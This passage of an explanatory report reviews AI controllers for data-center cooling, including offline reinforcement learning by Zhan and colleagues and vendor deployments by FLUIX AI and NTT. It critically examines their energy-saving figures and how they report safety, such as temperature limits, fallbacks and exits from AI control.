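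The networks learned through offline reinforcement learning, using only past records and no exploration in the live rooms. The records covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other. Every five minutes, a policy network produced the settings directly, without BCOOLER's search through candidates.

Zhan and colleagues report that their AI controller reduced the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use by 14% to 21%. In the second room, the ratio fell from about 6.0% to 4.85% when the AI controlled every unit. That is a good result for the units, but the saving equals only 1.2% of the servers' energy use. The ratio excludes the chillers and towers. Zhan and colleagues checked for an effect on that equipment and found no significant change in water temperature or pump speed when the AI took over, but they did not report the chillers' power.

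The largest savings, 20% and 21%, have a weak baseline. They come from 55 hours in one room and 24 hours in the other, in late October and November. The percentages match a comparison with a single seven-and-a-half-hour period of conventional control on 6 May. A fairer comparison came in the summer, when the AI controlled four units for two weeks and conventional control ran them for the next two. The AI used less energy at every level of server load, although the two controllers ran in different weeks.

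The main limit was 25°C (77°F) for the air in the cold aisles, the passages that supply the servers. During training, the software discouraged high temperatures with a penalty for each sensor:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(T − limit))

If T is in degrees Celsius, the penalty is 0.13 when the air is two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 when it is two degrees above. The network therefore learned to keep some distance from the limit. Unlike BCOOLER's filter, the penalty does not remove unsafe actions during operation.

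Other safeguards partly made up for this. The data center's operator first allowed the AI to control only four units in each room, so most of the cooling stayed under conventional control. The operator later raised the limit to six units, and finally to all 10 or 11. The software also discarded faulty sensor readings and sent the units an average of its latest five decisions.

Averaging reduces the effect of a single bad decision, but it also delays the full effect of a good one. If the fans are at 60% and the AI decides they should run at 100%, the first instruction sets them to only 68%. The next three set them to 76%, 84% and 92%, and the fans don't reach full speed until 20 minutes after the decision. That could be too slow if another cooling unit had failed. Zhan and colleagues describe no automatic return to conventional control.

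The live rooms had no observed temperature violations. Temperatures also stayed at or below 25°C during the conventional controller's two summer weeks, so violation counts do not distinguish the two controllers. If violations happened at random, 2,000 hours without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one every 670 hours, or 13 a year.

The researchers could test more freely on a small installation they built with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the cold-aisle temperature limit to 22°C (72°F), ran each of several controllers for six hours at three levels of load, and measured the share of time steps in which the aisle was above the limit. Some of the other learned controllers saved energy but repeatedly exceeded the limit, while the researchers' own controller never did.

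The researchers also tried multiplying the temperature penalty by 5 and by 10. No version broke the limit, so the test couldn't show whether a stronger penalty was safer. An ablation can show whether a safeguard helps only if the system sometimes fails without it. A small installation is a good place to test this because researchers can overload it or disconnect a sensor without putting anybody's service at risk.

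### Results from vendors and operators

In June 2026, FLUIX AI (2026), a company that sells cooling software, reported a live deployment at TenHats, a data center in Knoxville, Tennessee. Its controller ran the cooling directly for several months, within limits the operators set. The software ran on site, so losing the cloud connection could not interrupt it. The company reported that PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.27 and estimated a saving of 0.4 megawatt-hours a day, an average of about 17 kilowatts.

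The site was probably running well below its 2-megawatt capacity. A drop of 0.09 in PUE saves 17 kilowatts if the computers are drawing about 190 kilowatts, which would put the whole building at around 260 kilowatts. FLUIX AI projects a saving of up to 130 kilowatts at full load, assuming the same improvement in PUE, but says it still has to validate this. The actual saving may be smaller, because BCOOLER's percentage savings shrank as the load rose.

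Its safety result is "0 SLA excursions during full A.I.M.I. control periods". An SLA, or service-level agreement, sets the conditions that a data center promises its customers. The announcement does not give those conditions, how many hours the A.I.M.I. controller was in full control, or how often control went back to another system. If the controller handed over whenever the building became too warm, an excursion a few minutes later would not count. However, TenHats signed a contract to keep the controller running, which suggests that its managers were satisfied with it.

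The fallback at a site run by NTT, a Japanese technology company, is clearer. According to NTT's *AI in action saving energy cutting costs and keeping data centers cool*, the plant does not apply the AI's suggestions if someone has switched the optimizer to manual mode, if communication fails, or if settings go outside their defined ranges. Staff in a control center can also return to conventional control at any time. These rules closely resemble Google's and show that such safeguards are practical outside Google.

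NTT reports that its chillers used 19.1% less energy over the first few months, at the outdoor temperatures of that period. A figure for chillers alone can overstate the savings. BCOOLER often ran the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, and a measure that left out the towers would have counted the chillers' savings but not the towers' extra energy use.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports a 20% cut in supply-fan energy use and a 4% cut in water use in one pilot region. If those fans used a quarter of the cooling energy, the saving would be 5% of total cooling energy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be of little use for estimating what another operator could save.

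*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* reports an energy saving of 4.09% with no violations of temperature or humidity limits, both measured in a simulation of a real data center. The simulation was fairly accurate, with an average error of 1.86% for the plant's total power. But a simulated plant has only the faults its designers include, so the lack of violations cannot count as operating experience.

### Safety figures that operators can publish

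The live tests with the most information on safety used quite different measures:

| Test | Time under AI control | Main limits | Fallback | Published safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | About 45 days at each of two sites | 59 on settings and 24 on resulting conditions | Automatic and manual return to conventional control | How often each controller met each limit, for one site |
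| Lazic and colleagues | About a day for each version | A range and a maximum change for each fan and valve | None described | Share of data close to the targets |
| Zhan and colleagues | Over 2,000 hours across two rooms | 25°C in the cold aisles | None described | No violations, and the spread of temperatures |
| FLUIX AI | Several months, with no total hours | Limits set by the operators | Supervision by operators | No excursions during full control |

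When neither controller violates a limit, the spread of temperatures is more informative than the count of violations, though the count is easier to understand. For example, if the hottest aisle reached 24.8°C under the AI and 23.5°C under the old rules, both stayed within a 25°C limit, but the AI left much less room for a fault. Zhan and colleagues published the temperatures for both controllers over their two summer weeks, so readers could make this comparison.

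Operators can release such figures without revealing much about their buildings. Lazic and colleagues reported how far temperatures and pressures were from their targets without giving the targets, and compared monetary costs without stating the amounts. Luo and colleagues did not name their sites. Google employees worked on both papers, so the company has already allowed this kind of publication for other cooling controllers.

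The results would be useful to operators of other data centers. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* cites an Uptime Institute survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. The paper attributes much of the decline to concerns about new kinds of failure and decisions that nobody can explain.

None of the four tests in the table came with a count of unexpected exits from AI control, though such exits did happen in the Trane trials. Without that count, a good record under AI control is hard to interpret. For example, a controller might have no violations in 2,000 hours of AI control but 30 automatic exits, with the water becoming too warm within ten minutes of each one. None of those 30 violations would appear in the AI's record, although its decisions might have caused them all. An operator could avoid this problem by publishing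 the cause of each exit and including the next two hours in the AI's safety record.
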